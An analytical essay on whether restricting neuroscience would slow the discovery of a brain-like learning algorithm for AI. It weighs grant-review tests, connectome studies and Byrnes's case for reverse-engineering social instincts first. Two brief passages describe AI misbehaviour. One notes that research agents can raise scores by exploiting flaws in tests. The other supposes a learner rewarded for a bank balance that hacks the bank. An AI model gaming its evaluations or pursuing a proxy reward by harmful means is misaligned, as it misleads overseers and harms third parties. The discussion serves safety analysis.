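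*The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, adds a technical reason to doubt the resemblance. Attention multiplies one set of activities by another, whereas a network of neurons ordinarily multiplies activities by the strengths of its connections. Since 2021, neuroscientists have looked for this kind of attention in the brain, and some have proposed that it occurs in astrocytes, cells that support neurons.

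Some machine learning methods resemble the brain without having been borrowed from neuroscience. The same Transmitter essay credits neuroscience with dropout, a training method that switches off random units, and compares it to synapses that fail to transmit. But when Hinton and colleagues described the method in full in 2014, they said it was motivated by a theory about the role of sex in evolution.

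A broader citation analysis by Duarte (2026), *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI*, supports the same conclusion as the individual cases. It found that neuroscience takes mostly tools from AI, while AI takes mostly classical concepts from neuroscience, and that the connection is growing but narrow. Two commentaries listed on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page dispute the emphasis. One argues that citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence because people carry ideas between fields. Backpropagation is a fair example, since Rumelhart was a psychologist and Hinton had studied psychology. The other notes that the absolute number of brain-inspired AI papers is rising.

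If the concepts engineers borrow from neuroscience are classical ones, the time lag in the model is long. Slowing neuroscience today would then mostly affect AI decades from now, long after the chip limits the proposal relies on are likely to have changed.

### What neuroscience could still supply

AI's past borrowing from neuroscience may be a poor guide to the future, since neuroscientists can now observe the brain in far more detail. *NeuroAI and Beyond* came out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation held in August 2025 for about seventy researchers and programme managers. It argues that specific findings about neural circuits are only now within reach. Neuroscientists have mapped the fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They can record from thousands of neurons at once and switch chosen cell types on or off to see what changes.

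The authors expect scaling alone to leave some weaknesses of current AI unfixed. One is inefficiency. They estimate that training a frontier language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity, or about 14,000 times what a human brain uses in twenty years. Another is that most deployed systems stop learning when training ends. Developers can give a model documents to look up or a longer text to work from, but neither has a lasting effect on the model, and further training can damage what it learned earlier.

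The paper's proposed remedy is probably the best candidate for a learning algorithm that engineers might take from the brain. The hippocampus stores an episode after one or a few exposures, while the cortex learns slowly and extracts what many episodes have in common. During sleep the hippocampus replays its episodes to the cortex, so new memories can enter long-term knowledge without overwriting old ones. Chemicals such as dopamine, noradrenaline and acetylcholine control whether each region learns and how much. The general theory dates from the 1990s, so nobody can withhold it now. Neuroscientists still have to work out the details, such as how the brain selects which episodes to replay and what changes in the cortex during replay.

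The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* attributes much of the gap between how much data animals and artificial networks need to what animals inherit. A genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution had to compress its solutions into rules for growing one. The essay calls this the genomic bottleneck and suggests using it as an algorithm, so that artificial networks start with useful structure instead of random numbers. Engineers could search for such growth rules by simulated evolution, without waiting for biologists to discover them.

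Marblestone instead thinks the gap lies in training signals, which determine what a system learns. In his view, engineers have substantially mastered the other two parts of modern AI, architectures and learning rules, while training signals remain deeply underexplored. Large language models learn from a very simple signal, the error in predicting the next word, whereas animals seem to use a great many. Marblestone points to fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending its own signals to its own part of the fly's learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons signal how well each note matches a remembered song while the bird practises, but stop signalling errors when it sings to a mate.

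This view complicates the case for the proposal. If engineers already have good enough learning rules, research on how the cortex learns is less dangerous than supporters fear, because engineers would learn little they need from it. But better training signals might be what lets a system learn from little data, as when an infant who finds faces and voices rewarding gathers the right data for learning language. In that case, research on the brain's innate signals, which Byrnes and others want to encourage for the sake of safety, would also speed up AI. Marblestone does not expect quick results, because he thinks testing Byrnes's theory would take brain-mapping megaprojects, new research groups and probably more than a few years.

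The roadmap in *NeuroAI and Beyond* is also slow. It projects a coarse digital twin of a mouse brain within five years, a primate version in ten and a human one in twenty, and warns that five-year projections in fast-moving fields tend to be optimistic. The paper also concedes that a wiring map alone does not produce behaviour. The Transmitter essay on the brain's lack of exclusive rights makes this objection more strongly, pointing out that developers know every connection in ChatGPT but this has not given them any immediate or deep understanding of how it works. The rate for neuroscience is therefore probably not constant. It looks low for the next several years and higher afterwards, if recording and mapping improve as hoped.

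### Why engineers may get there first

In a 2024 critique of NeuroAI that Murray quotes, the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman explained the historical pattern by arguing that the strongest constraints on an algorithm come from the problem it has to solve. In his view, engineers solve such problems for a living, and their solutions often turn out to be good models of the brain.

Murray's example is the Kalman filter, a method for estimating where something is from noisy measurements. Rudolf Kálmán published it in 1960, and NASA engineers adapted it the following winter because they needed to work out the position of a spacecraft on its way round the Moon from irregular sightings. Any resemblance to the brain played no part in their choice. Cognitive scientists found in 1995 that the filter predicted how people move their arms in the dark, and in 2007 theorists proposed a neural circuit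 that could compute it.

Gershman suggests a weaker role for neuroscience, looking for convergence. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find it in the brain, that is a good clue that the engineers are on the right track. Supporters of the proposal should take this role seriously, because engineers discard many ideas after small, disappointing tests, and evidence that the brain uses one of them could persuade a company to spend much more on it. Neuroscience would then speed up machine learning without inventing anything. However, neuroscientists have often looked for algorithms that engineers had already adopted, which does little to speed up the engineers' work.

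Sutton gave a different reason in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power, chiefly search and learning, eventually beat systems built on researchers' own understanding. Chess programs that searched deeply beat programs full of human chess knowledge, and general methods also won in speech and image recognition. Marblestone reports that by about 2020 many people in AI had accepted this conclusion.

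"The Bitter Lesson" is weaker evidence against a brain-derived learning algorithm than people sometimes assume. Sutton objected to building human knowledge of a subject into AI systems, and a rule for learning efficiently would itself be a general method, like his own temporal-difference learning. The essay also assumes that computing power keeps getting cheaper, which may not be true for developers under chip limits.

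David Sussillo, who co-authored the 2022 call for investment in NeuroAI, spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while also holding a post at Stanford. In a 2026 interview with The Transmitter, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*, he discusses how the two fields diverged and where they might still meet. According to the site's caption, AI helps neuroscience in the short term, and neuroscience may help AI in the long term. That timing weakens the case for the proposal, because its supporters mainly want to gain time in the next few years, when machine learning is more likely to produce the algorithm.

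For the next ten years, then, the example in which halving neuroscience lowers the chance from 55% to 50% looks more realistic than the one in which the chance falls to 39%. The main reason for doubt is that engineers have had little need to use data efficiently while the internet supplied so much of it, so their record at scaling systems up may not predict how well they can make systems learn from less.

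### Tests of brain-inspired and data-efficient systems

A few recent experiments test small systems that their makers modelled on the brain or trained on about as much language as a child hears. In June 2025 the company Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network with 27 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It has a slow module for abstract planning and a fast module for detailed computation. Its designers, Guan Wang and colleagues, likened the modules to brain regions that work at different speeds.

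Researchers tested the system on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Trained on about 1,000 puzzles, without the pretraining on general text that language models get, the system scored 40.3% on the first version of the test and 5% on the harder second version. Several much larger language models scored lower at the time.

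ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested the system on puzzles that its makers had not seen. It scored 32% on the first version of the benchmark and 2% on the second. ARC Prize then removed or replaced parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Replacing the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of the same size hardly changed the score. Much of the performance came from an outer loop, in which the system repeatedly reworks its own answer, and from extra training puzzles that its makers had created by recolouring, rotating and flipping the originals.

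In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, simplified the design further. Her Tiny Recursive Model uses one two-layer network with 7 million parameters, about a quarter as many as before, and she dropped the biological justification as unnecessary. The model scored about 45% on the first version of the test and 8% on the second.

These results weaken the case that the brain supplied the useful idea, at least for this design. They are much less informative about sample efficiency in general. Training used up to 1,000 transformed versions of each puzzle, which turned 1,000 puzzles into as many as a million. Both systems also train on the example grids of the test puzzles, so an entirely new puzzle requires more training, and neither can do anything except the kind of puzzle it trained on. People solve such puzzles with abilities they acquired doing other things. The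 experiments do show that a small team can test a new design with little computing, since a training run takes only a few days on a handful of data-centre chips.

The BabyLM Challenge tests data efficiency more directly. Teams train a language model on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, or 10 million in a stricter track, and the organisers test its grammar and understanding. In 2023 the best entries, which used a modified transformer called LTG-BERT, scored higher overall than models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried giving their models simple material first, as parents do with children, but most of them gained little.

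The 2024 contest drew 31 entries. The winner combined two standard training tasks, predicting the next word and filling in blanks. In the track that added pictures to the text, which is closer to a child's experience, no entry beat the organisers' own baselines. The organisers found that entries using more computation generally scored higher.

BabyLM therefore suggests that ordinary engineering can recover a good deal of a child's efficiency with language, although grammar tests cover only a small part of what a ten-year-old knows. The link between computation and scores matters for chip controls because a team can make up for scarce data by going over the same text many times. A system can therefore be efficient with data and still need many chips. Supporters of the proposal worry most about an algorithm that saves both data and computation, but BabyLM directly measures only the savings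 in data.

In 2025, Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner of Johns Hopkins University asked how much of the brain's visual processing could come from structure alone. They built transformers, fully connected networks and convolutional networks of various sizes, left them untrained, and compared their responses to pictures with brain activity recorded from people and monkeys looking at the same pictures. Enlarging the transformers and fully connected networks made little difference. But as the convolutional networks gained more features, their responses came to resemble activity in the visual cortex much more closely, and the best of them rivalled conventional networks trained on large numbers of images.

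The result supports the idea that inherited wiring gives animals a head start. It provides little evidence about learning, because the experimenters measured resemblance to brain activity, not how quickly a network learns a new skill. They also needed brain recordings to fit the mapping from each network to the cortex. The structure that worked was convolution, which engineers have had for more than forty years.

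None of these experiments compares a learning rule taken from the brain with backpropagation across many skills, using the same small amount of data and computation for both. If the brain's rule clearly did better in such a test, that would be the strongest evidence that the algorithm is more likely to come from neuroscience than from machine learning.

### AI systems as the researchers

The model needs a third route if AI systems can do the research themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that, on its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern, a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI says people still set the research priorities. The company hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic also reported in September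 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

Both companies measured their own systems. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people supervised the part that Claude led. OpenAI's agents needed a person to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. In an independent test published in July 2026, Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both sets of results.

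Finding a new learning algorithm may suit these systems better than open-ended research does. The experiments can be small and scored numerically, and an agent can run thousands of variations overnight if someone has written a good test. Choosing which ideas deserve a larger trial is harder. MIT FutureTech's work on language models suggests that some of the best innovations look unimpressive on a few chips, so an agent that follows the score would discard them. Agents can also raise the score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of finding a more efficient algorithm, so someone has to check the best results. If people still choose the questions and judge the answers, automation speeds up the machine learning search for an algorithm without replacing the researchers.

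Adding the third route to the model makes neuroscience matter less. If automated research finds the algorithm at a rate of 0.10 a year, on top of the original 0.02 for neuroscience and 0.06 for machine learning, the ten-year chance of discovery rises from 55% to 83%. Halving the neuroscience rate then lowers the chance only to 82%, or to 78% if the neuroscience and machine-learning rates are swapped. The 0.10 rate is invented, and a constant rate is especially doubtful here because the companies expect the systems to improve quickly.

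Automated researchers would also make restraint less effective in a way that the figures leave out. *NeuroAI and Beyond* says that biological insights go unused for years because the people who could use them don't understand their importance. An AI system that can read all of neuroscience and write working code might not have that problem. Even if neuroscientists withheld new results, the system would still have decades of published ones, including any that engineers have overlooked.

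The AI systems doing the research need many chips, at least until they succeed, so governments that wanted to slow this route would have more influence over the companies' data centres than over neuroscience laboratories.

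## Separating research on learning algorithms from medical neuroscience

Neuroscience may be the less likely source of an efficient learning algorithm, but slowing the relevant research could still be worthwhile if patients lost almost nothing. That depends on whether grant reviewers can tell which research is relevant.

Patients could lose a lot if restrictions on learning algorithms also slowed medical neuroscience. The Global Burden of Disease study estimated that 3.4 billion people, or 43% of the world's population, had a condition of the nervous system in 2021. People lost 443 million years of healthy life to these conditions that year, through early death and illness. Stroke alone killed about 7 million people. The World Health Organization estimates that 57 million people have dementia and about 50 million have epilepsy. Much of this burden has little to do with how brains learn, since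 the total includes migraine and nerve damage from diabetes. Even so, if a badly drawn restriction delayed by one year a treatment that would cut the burden by 1%, people would lose about 4.4 million years of healthy life.

### Three tests for a research project

A reviewer could put three questions to any project.

- **General rule:** are the researchers looking for the general rule by which synapses change with experience?
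- **Code:** could a programmer write the result as code that runs without a brain, and would engineers gain something they don't already have?
- **Treatment:** does a treatment, either in use or in trials, depend on the result?

One example of a general learning rule comes from the hippocampus. According to *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens*, a single large electrical event in a neuron's branches can strengthen the inputs that were active within seconds of it, whether those inputs came before or after it. A programmer could write this rule in a few lines of code. By contrast, the finding that a certain protein kills a certain type of cell may deserve a Nobel Prize, but it's useless for training a neural network.

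If the first two answers are yes and the third is no, reviewers should consider slowing the project. If either of the first two answers is no, they should leave it alone. If all three are yes, the same finding could help both patients and AI developers, and there is no formula for deciding what to do.

| Research | General rule? | New and usable code? | Treatment depends on it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
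| How Alzheimer's disease damages synapses | No | No | Yes | Medical |
| Replacing lost dopamine in Parkinson's disease | No | No | Yes | Medical |
| How dopamine neurons compute prediction errors | Yes | Mostly not new | Not directly | Unclear |
| How reward timing affects learning, including in addiction | Yes | Possibly | Not yet | Candidate for slowing, with a medical claim |
| Epilepsy circuits | No | No | Yes | Medical |
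| Brain-computer interfaces that restore speech | No | No | Yes | Medical |
| Brain-computer interfaces used to study learning | Yes | Possibly | No | Candidate for slowing |
| Timed stimulation after stroke or spinal injury | Yes | Not new | Yes | Unclear |
| Building cortical learning rules into AI | Yes | Yes | No | Candidate for slowing |

### Applying the tests

Papers on Alzheimer's disease often have "synaptic plasticity" in their titles, so a reviewer who searched for that phrase would stop much of this research by mistake. In 2002 Dominic Walsh, Dennis Selkoe and colleagues injected small clumps of the protein amyloid-beta into the brains of rats and found that the clumps blocked long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of synapses after intense activity. Neuroscientists had known about long-term potentiation since 1973, and the team used it to measure damage, not to look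 for a new learning rule. Lecanemab, an antibody that removes amyloid, was developed without an equation for learning. It had a modest benefit, slowing decline by 27% over 18 months in a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's disease.

Epilepsy treatment is at least as clearly separate from research on learning algorithms. Surgeons can implant a device that detects the electrical pattern that precedes a patient's seizures and responds with brief electrical pulses. In a 2011 trial with 191 patients, seizures fell by 38% in those whose device delivered pulses and by 17% in those whose device didn't. Doctors need to know where seizures start and how they spread, but this information varies from patient to patient and doesn't reveal a general learning algorithm.

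Dopamine is relevant both to treating Parkinson's disease and to research on learning algorithms. Levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, became a treatment in the 1960s, about thirty years before anyone linked dopamine to prediction errors. That theory later helped explain some effects of the medicine. In 2004 Michael Frank and colleagues found that patients off their medication learned better from bad outcomes than from good ones, and that medication reversed the pattern. This may help explain why some patients on dopamine drugs start to gamble or shop compulsively. A 2010 survey of 3,090 patients found such problems in 17% of those taking dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine, and in 7% of the others. Doctors can lower the dose without knowing the theory, but knowing it gives them a reason to look for these problems.

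*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes the circuit that computes reward prediction errors. When Naoshige Uchida's team at Harvard stimulated one type of neuron in the mouse striatum, dopamine neurons fired in a burst and were then inhibited. Because the inhibition comes later, the dopamine neurons roughly subtract what just happened from what is happening now, which is the core of temporal-difference learning. The dopamine neurons did this even in untrained mice. Temporal-difference learning is a general rule that can run as code, but engineers have had that code since the 1980s, so restricting this research would achieve little.

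Research on addiction is harder to classify. In 2004 David Redish proposed that addictive drugs cause a dopamine surge that learning can never cancel, so the brain keeps raising the value it assigns to the drug. In 2007 Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested a prediction of the theory on rats using cocaine, and it failed. The medicines doctors use for addiction, such as methadone and nicotine replacement, came from pharmacology rather than from theories of this kind.

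A newer finding might help both smokers and AI engineers. UCSF (2026) reports that Dennis Burke and Vijay Namboodiri taught mice to associate a sound with sugar water. Some mice had trials 30 to 60 seconds apart, and others waited five to ten minutes or more. Over the same total time, the mice with long waits learned as much as mice that had 20 times as many trials. Namboodiri plans to investigate whether the finding could speed up AI. He also suggests that it might explain how nicotine patches work, because a constant supply of nicotine would weaken the link between a cue and a reward.

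On the three tests, this project is a candidate for slowing. Nicotine patches were on sale decades before the experiment, so no treatment depends on it yet. However, the mice learned more per reward, not more per hour. A program working through a fixed dataset has no waiting time, so engineers would have to find an equivalent before the result could reduce the data they need. A reviewer would be weighing the benefit to smokers against the benefit to AI, and both are speculative.

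Brain-computer interfaces, which record brain activity and turn it into commands, involve both medical neuroscience and learning algorithms. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues described a man with motor neurone disease whose implant turned his attempts to speak into text with about 97% accuracy, from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Sitaraman's *Brain-Computer Interface Lets Users Communicate Using Thoughts* reports on later work that decodes inner speech for people with severe speech impairments. The decoder is a computer program that needs a recording of brain activity to work, and engineers took most of its methods from machine learning.

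Neuroscientists can also use brain-computer interfaces to look for the cortex's learning rule. According to MIT, they have struggled to find out whether each neuron gets its own teaching signal, as each unit does in backpropagation, because nobody knows how any one neuron contributes to ordinary behaviour. With an interface, the experimenter decides which neurons control the outcome. Francioni and colleagues trained mice this way and found signals in the branches of cortical neurons that differed in sign depending on whether the neuron helped or hurt performance. Disrupting these signals with light impaired learning. No treatment depends on this work, but it bears directly on how the brain assigns credit. Because medical research uses much the same equipment, a funder would have to judge each project by the question the team is asking.

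Treatments that help people recover from stroke and injury use learning rules directly. In a 2021 trial of 108 people with arm weakness long after a stroke, Jesse Dawson and colleagues had therapists stimulate the vagus nerve, in the neck, as patients in one group practised movements. The stimulation is thought to release chemicals that help recently active synapses strengthen. Three months after the clinic sessions, 47% of this group had a clinically meaningful improvement, compared with 24% of those who did the same exercises with sham stimulation.

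The link to a specific rule is clearest in spinal cord injury. In the late 1990s, experiments established that a synapse tends to strengthen if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and to weaken if the order is reversed. The usual formula is:

Δw = A₊e^(−Δt/τ) if Δt > 0, and Δw = −A₋e^(Δt/τ) if Δt < 0

Here Δw is the change in the synapse's strength, Δt is the time from the sender's firing to the receiver's, A₊ and A₋ set the size of the change, and τ, about 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the effect fades. Clinicians apply the rule by stimulating the motor cortex and a nerve in the arm or leg so that both signals reach the same spinal cord synapses at almost the same time. According to *Timing-dependent synergies between noninvasive motor cortex and spinal cord stimulation*, the response is best when the signals arrive within several milliseconds of each other.

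*Targeting Sensory and Motor Integration for Recovery of Movement After CNS Injury* describes an early study in which 17 minutes of paired stimulation increased the force of patients' index fingers for up to 80 minutes. Longer courses have had longer-lasting effects. *Enhancing neurorehabilitation by targeting beneficial plasticity* summarises a controlled study of 38 people with chronic injuries, in which ten sessions improved hand use and walking, and the gains lasted at least six months. These studies are small, but a general learning rule made the treatment possible.

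The timing rule also shows a weakness in the treatment test. A reviewer in 1996 would have found no treatment that depended on the rule. Clinicians first tried paired stimulation on the human motor cortex around 2000 and on injured spinal cords about a decade later. Without the rule, they might have found the right interval by trial and error, but they would have had much less reason to look. Engineers have known the formula for more than 25 years and have not used it to build anything that rivals backpropagation. Withholding the rule would therefore have hurt patients and barely slowed AI.

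A project that tries to build cortical learning rules into AI is the easiest to classify as research on learning algorithms, because its purpose is to produce general code and no treatment depends on it. Patients could still benefit eventually. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN NeuroAI Workshop Meeting Summary* (2024) records that participants discussed energy-efficient hardware for medical devices and brain-computer interfaces. An implant that could learn a patient's changing seizure patterns on a tiny battery would be useful, and it would need an efficient learning algorithm.

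A project can also sound like a search for an efficient learning algorithm without being one. KIOS's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* describes how Ben Cowley's team shrank a model of one part of the monkey visual system from 60 million variables to 10,000 with little loss of performance. But the team started with an already trained model and removed the parts it didn't need. The result shows that a finished visual system can be small, but it doesn't show how a brain or a machine could learn one from little data.

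### What a wiring map reveals about learning

Connectomics doesn't belong to a single category in the table, because one map can serve every kind of research listed there. Byrnes nonetheless argued in 2023 that speeding up mapping would be good. He reasoned that the connections in an adult cortex, like the numbers inside a trained AI model, record what was learned and give only indirect evidence of the learning procedure. He also thinks another map would add little to the already enormous literature on how the cortex is built.

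He expects maps to help far more with the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he says contain hundreds of specialised circuits. Researchers mostly don't trace these circuits unless they are relevant to a well-studied disease, as the circuits that control hunger are to obesity. He wants to understand these regions first because of their role in social instincts. He also likes the idea that maps would keep whole brain emulation as an option.

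The history of a large American programme mostly supports him. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, set out in *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)* to "revolutionize machine learning by reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain". One goal was one-shot learning, in which a system learns from a single example. Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* reported the budget. The main result, in April 2025, was a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. The researchers had also recorded the activity of 76,000 cells while the mouse watched videos.

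John Ngai, director of the NIH BRAIN Initiative, wrote in *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* that the answer to whether studying how the brain learns can improve AI is now closer to yes. But the discoveries he listed were wiring patterns particular to certain cell types, the ways some cells slow a circuit down, and a better understanding of how the brain processes what it sees. None of them is a rule for how synapses change. After about ten years, a programme that set out to find the cortex's learning rules has produced an excellent map but has not found the rules.

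The best evidence against Byrnes comes from the elephantnose fish, an African fish that senses its surroundings with electric pulses. Its own pulses would drown out everything else if its brain didn't learn to predict and cancel them. Perks, Petkova, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome analysis of a cerebellum-like circuit for sensory prediction*, mapped the brain region that does this and built a computer model of it. *Electric Fish Keep From Blinding Themselves With These Brain Cells*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, reports that the map showed the region always pairs cells that learn fast with cells that learn slowly. The fast cells are easily misled by random noise, and the slow cells provide stability. The model suggests how such a circuit can keep learning as conditions change, which deployed AI systems mostly can't do.

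In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) call the work the most complete mechanistic model of learning in any vertebrate brain so far. They work at Google and helped make the map, so they have an interest in the claim. But the finding is a problem for the view that maps record only what an animal has learned, because the way fast and slow learners connect is part of the algorithm.

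Still, the map alone could not have been enough. Neuroscientists reported in 1997 that synapses in this region follow a timing rule, and *Generalization of learned responses in the mormyrid electrosensory lobe* (Dempsey, Abbott and Sawtell, 2019) modelled the learning from recordings before anyone had a map. The 2026 model also used earlier recordings to set its behaviour. The region resembles the cerebellum, which has a far more regular layout than the cortex. Neuroscientists also knew what the region was for before they started, which they don't know for most of the cortex. The principle was not new to engineers either, who had experimented with pairs of fast- and slow-changing connections since the 1980s.

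So Byrnes is probably right about a single map of an adult cortex, but his argument applies less well to what mapping could become. If mapping gets cheap enough, researchers could map many animals at different stages of learning and compare them. In 2021, a team led by Daniel Witvliet did something similar for development, publishing the wiring of eight roundworms of different ages. Participants at the NIH meeting called for "dynamic connectomes" that capture how a network changes over time, which a single map doesn't show. A map of a newborn's cortex could also reveal inherited structure, which may be more useful to engineers than the rule for changing it.

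The scale of the work gives some reassurance. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times the size of the MICrONS sample, and a human brain is about 1,000 times larger than a mouse brain. Existing maps are already useful for studying innate behaviour. Januszewski and Jain describe a new map of a male fruit fly with over 166,000 neurons, which biologists can compare with maps of females to study courtship and aggression. They also hope that mapping will eventually help with Alzheimer's disease, depression and schizophrenia, though they give no date.

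Companies that want the algorithm seem to share some of Byrnes's doubts about static maps. The Biological Computing Co. (2026), a San Francisco start-up, feeds images into living neurons, records their responses and uses the results to improve AI models. An outside neuroscientist quoted in its press release said the company was using the cultures to discover learning rules. A press release is poor evidence that the method works, but a culture, unlike a static map, can be observed while it changes. Flourish, valued at $2.5 billion according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), is also trying to make AI more efficient by modelling it on the brain. If such firms start buying maps in bulk, that would suggest Byrnes has underestimated what engineers can learn from them.

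For now, slowing connectomics would be a mistake, because it would set back medicine and the study of innate drives a lot and delay the discovery of the learning algorithm only a little. The exception might be a project designed to map the cortex repeatedly during learning and extract the learning rule.

### Whether reviewers could hold the line

The main objection to this separation is that scientists doing basic research on learning can truthfully describe the same experiment as medicine or as AI. In 2025 William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama imaged individual synapses in the mouse cortex during learning and found that different parts of the same neuron follow different rules. UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* presented this as useful for designing AI and for treating addiction, post-traumatic stress disorder and Alzheimer's disease. NIH provided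 most of the funding, including through its institutes for neurological disorders, mental health and deafness. A policy that exempted health funders would not have covered this project.

On the three tests, this finding is a candidate for slowing, and Wright and Komiyama, who reported it, provide some support for that. They write in *Thanks for the memories* that there is "still a long way to go" before it leads to therapies, but that it may help make AI models more efficient. However, the same was true of the timing rule in 1997. Many diseases disturb synapses, and it's hard to repair a process without knowing how it normally works.

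Reviewers would also make mistakes, and even careful ones would mostly stop the wrong projects, because few projects seek a general learning rule. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 200 of 10,000 neuroscience grants fund such projects, and that reviewers catch 80% of these and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. They would flag 160 grants correctly and 490 by mistake, so about three-quarters of the flagged projects would be harmless. If a second panel with the same accuracy checked the flagged grants, 128 correct flags and about 25 mistaken ones would remain. That is much better for medicine, but the two panels would miss 72 of the 200. In practice, the second panel would do worse than this, because an application that misleads one set of experts will often mislead another.

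Applicants would also adapt to the treatment test. A team that wanted to find the cortex's learning rule could add a paragraph on dementia to its proposal without changing the experiment. The proposals with the most optimistic medical claims would then do best, unless reviewers required applicants to name a treatment and explain why developing it would require the result.

Supporters of the proposal can answer that they don't need to sort all of neuroscience. Most of the projects in the table are easy to classify, and the medical ones include nearly everything that patients benefit from today. A funder could apply the proposal only to projects whose stated aim is to turn a biological rule into a working learning system, and exempt every experiment on animals or patients. IARPA's aims for MICrONS would have met that description. The agency could have paid for the map, which medicine can use,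 without paying anyone to turn it into machine-learning algorithms. Patients would then lose little beyond some future devices.

The drawback is that turning a published rule into code takes little work. Anyone could read Wright and Komiyama's paper and try several learning rules in one artificial neuron, and AI agents can already run many such trials. A narrow restriction would therefore be safe for medicine mainly because it left the informative experiments unrestricted. To delay the algorithm by much, funders would also have to restrict basic research on plasticity, where the tests are least reliable and which might produce the next treatment for a spinal injury.

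A reasonable compromise is to use the tests to decide which projects get extra money and which get a second review, but not to stop experiments. An unnecessary review means some weeks of paperwork for a laboratory, but wrongly stopping an experiment could deprive patients of a treatment. Funders could also exempt any team working with patients, since the trials of timed stimulation show how clinicians can turn a general learning rule into a therapy.

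## Studying innate drives and social instincts first

Funders can also change the order of discoveries without stopping any research, by paying for the work they want finished first. Byrnes wants neuroscientists to work out how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce compassion and other social instincts before anyone works out how the cortex learns, ideally long before.

His argument concerns the reward function that a builder of brain-like AI would have to write. In *Two subsystems* he sorts possible drives into three categories. Category A covers drives that a machine may need to become generally intelligent, such as curiosity, or an attraction to human speech that keeps it from spending its time on the shapes of clouds. Category B is everything else in the human steering subsystem, including sympathy, guilt and a sense of fairness. Category C is anything else a programmer might invent,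 such as a reward for raising a bank balance.

Byrnes puts sympathy in category B because some people manage without much of it. He has known high-functioning sociopaths who understood science and carried out elaborate plans. He writes that such people can answer quiz questions about ethics correctly, but the answers don't motivate them. People would call a machine generally intelligent if it could do everything these sociopaths can do. The comparison is limited because they still have some social instincts and grew up among others who had the usual ones. Nobody has observed a human mind develop without any social instincts.

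If Byrnes is right and developers understand the cortex first, they would probably give their capable learner a reward that is easy to write, such as an increase in a bank balance. That would work for a while, until the machine became competent enough to raise the balance by hacking the bank. Byrnes expects developers to start working out how to write compassion in code only around then, and they might run out of time. If they worked out compassion first, the code for it would be ready when the learner arrived, and that work would have done little to help anyone build the learner.

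Jeff Hawkins, who shares much of Byrnes's picture of the brain, thinks it is safe to reverse-engineer the cortex alone. In Byrnes's paraphrase, Hawkins compares the cortex to a map on a table, which has no goals and so does nothing dangerous. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex and leave it idle. Anyone who wants it to act will attach a reward function, and Hawkins says little about how to design one.

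### Two questions about reward

Byrnes divides research on reward into the study of how a reward changes an animal's later behavior and the study of what makes the brain issue the reward.

The formula for temporal-difference learning is δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). Scientists who study how reward changes behaviour want to know how the brain computes the error δ and uses it to update its expectations V, while those who study what determines reward want to know where the reward r comes from. Experimenters can study how reward changes behaviour without knowing what determines it, because rats reliably like cheese and dislike electric shocks, and both can be used without asking why. Byrnes's impression is that neuroscientists have published many thousands of papers on how reward changes behaviour and practically none that directly address what determines it.

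Byrnes's complaint is too strong for bodily needs. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, cite experiments in which researchers produced thirst, itch or nausea in rodents by stimulating particular groups of cells. His complaint fits social instincts much better, and those are the ones he cares about.

He makes the same complaint about AI, saying that reinforcement learning researchers have put far more work into maximising reward functions than into deciding what the functions should contain. He sees a few useful ideas, including curiosity and inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers someone's goals from their behaviour, but he wants dozens more. In his list of research priorities, he gives reward function design four stars out of five and reverse-engineering human social instincts five.

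### How an innate circuit could respond to a learned idea

Anyone who tries to write down a social instinct runs into what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem. Marblestone's essay in Asterisk gives the example of feeling shame after making a mistake in front of a scientist you admire. On Byrnes's theory, the steering subsystem produces the unpleasant part of that shame. But the genome specifies the subsystem's circuits, and it can't contain an entry for "important scientist". That concept forms in the cortex during life, in neurons that nobody could have picked out in advance.

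Byrnes proposes a set of learned predictors that he calls thought assessors. He places them mainly in the striatum and nearby regions such as the amygdala, so they belong to the learning subsystem, but each one learns to predict a particular signal from the steering subsystem. There may be hundreds or thousands of them.

Laughter is his most developed example. He thinks it evolved as a signal that a fight is only play, and he proposes an innate rule for it:

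- **If** the hypothalamus and brainstem receive some evidence of danger,
- **and** they receive stronger evidence of safety,
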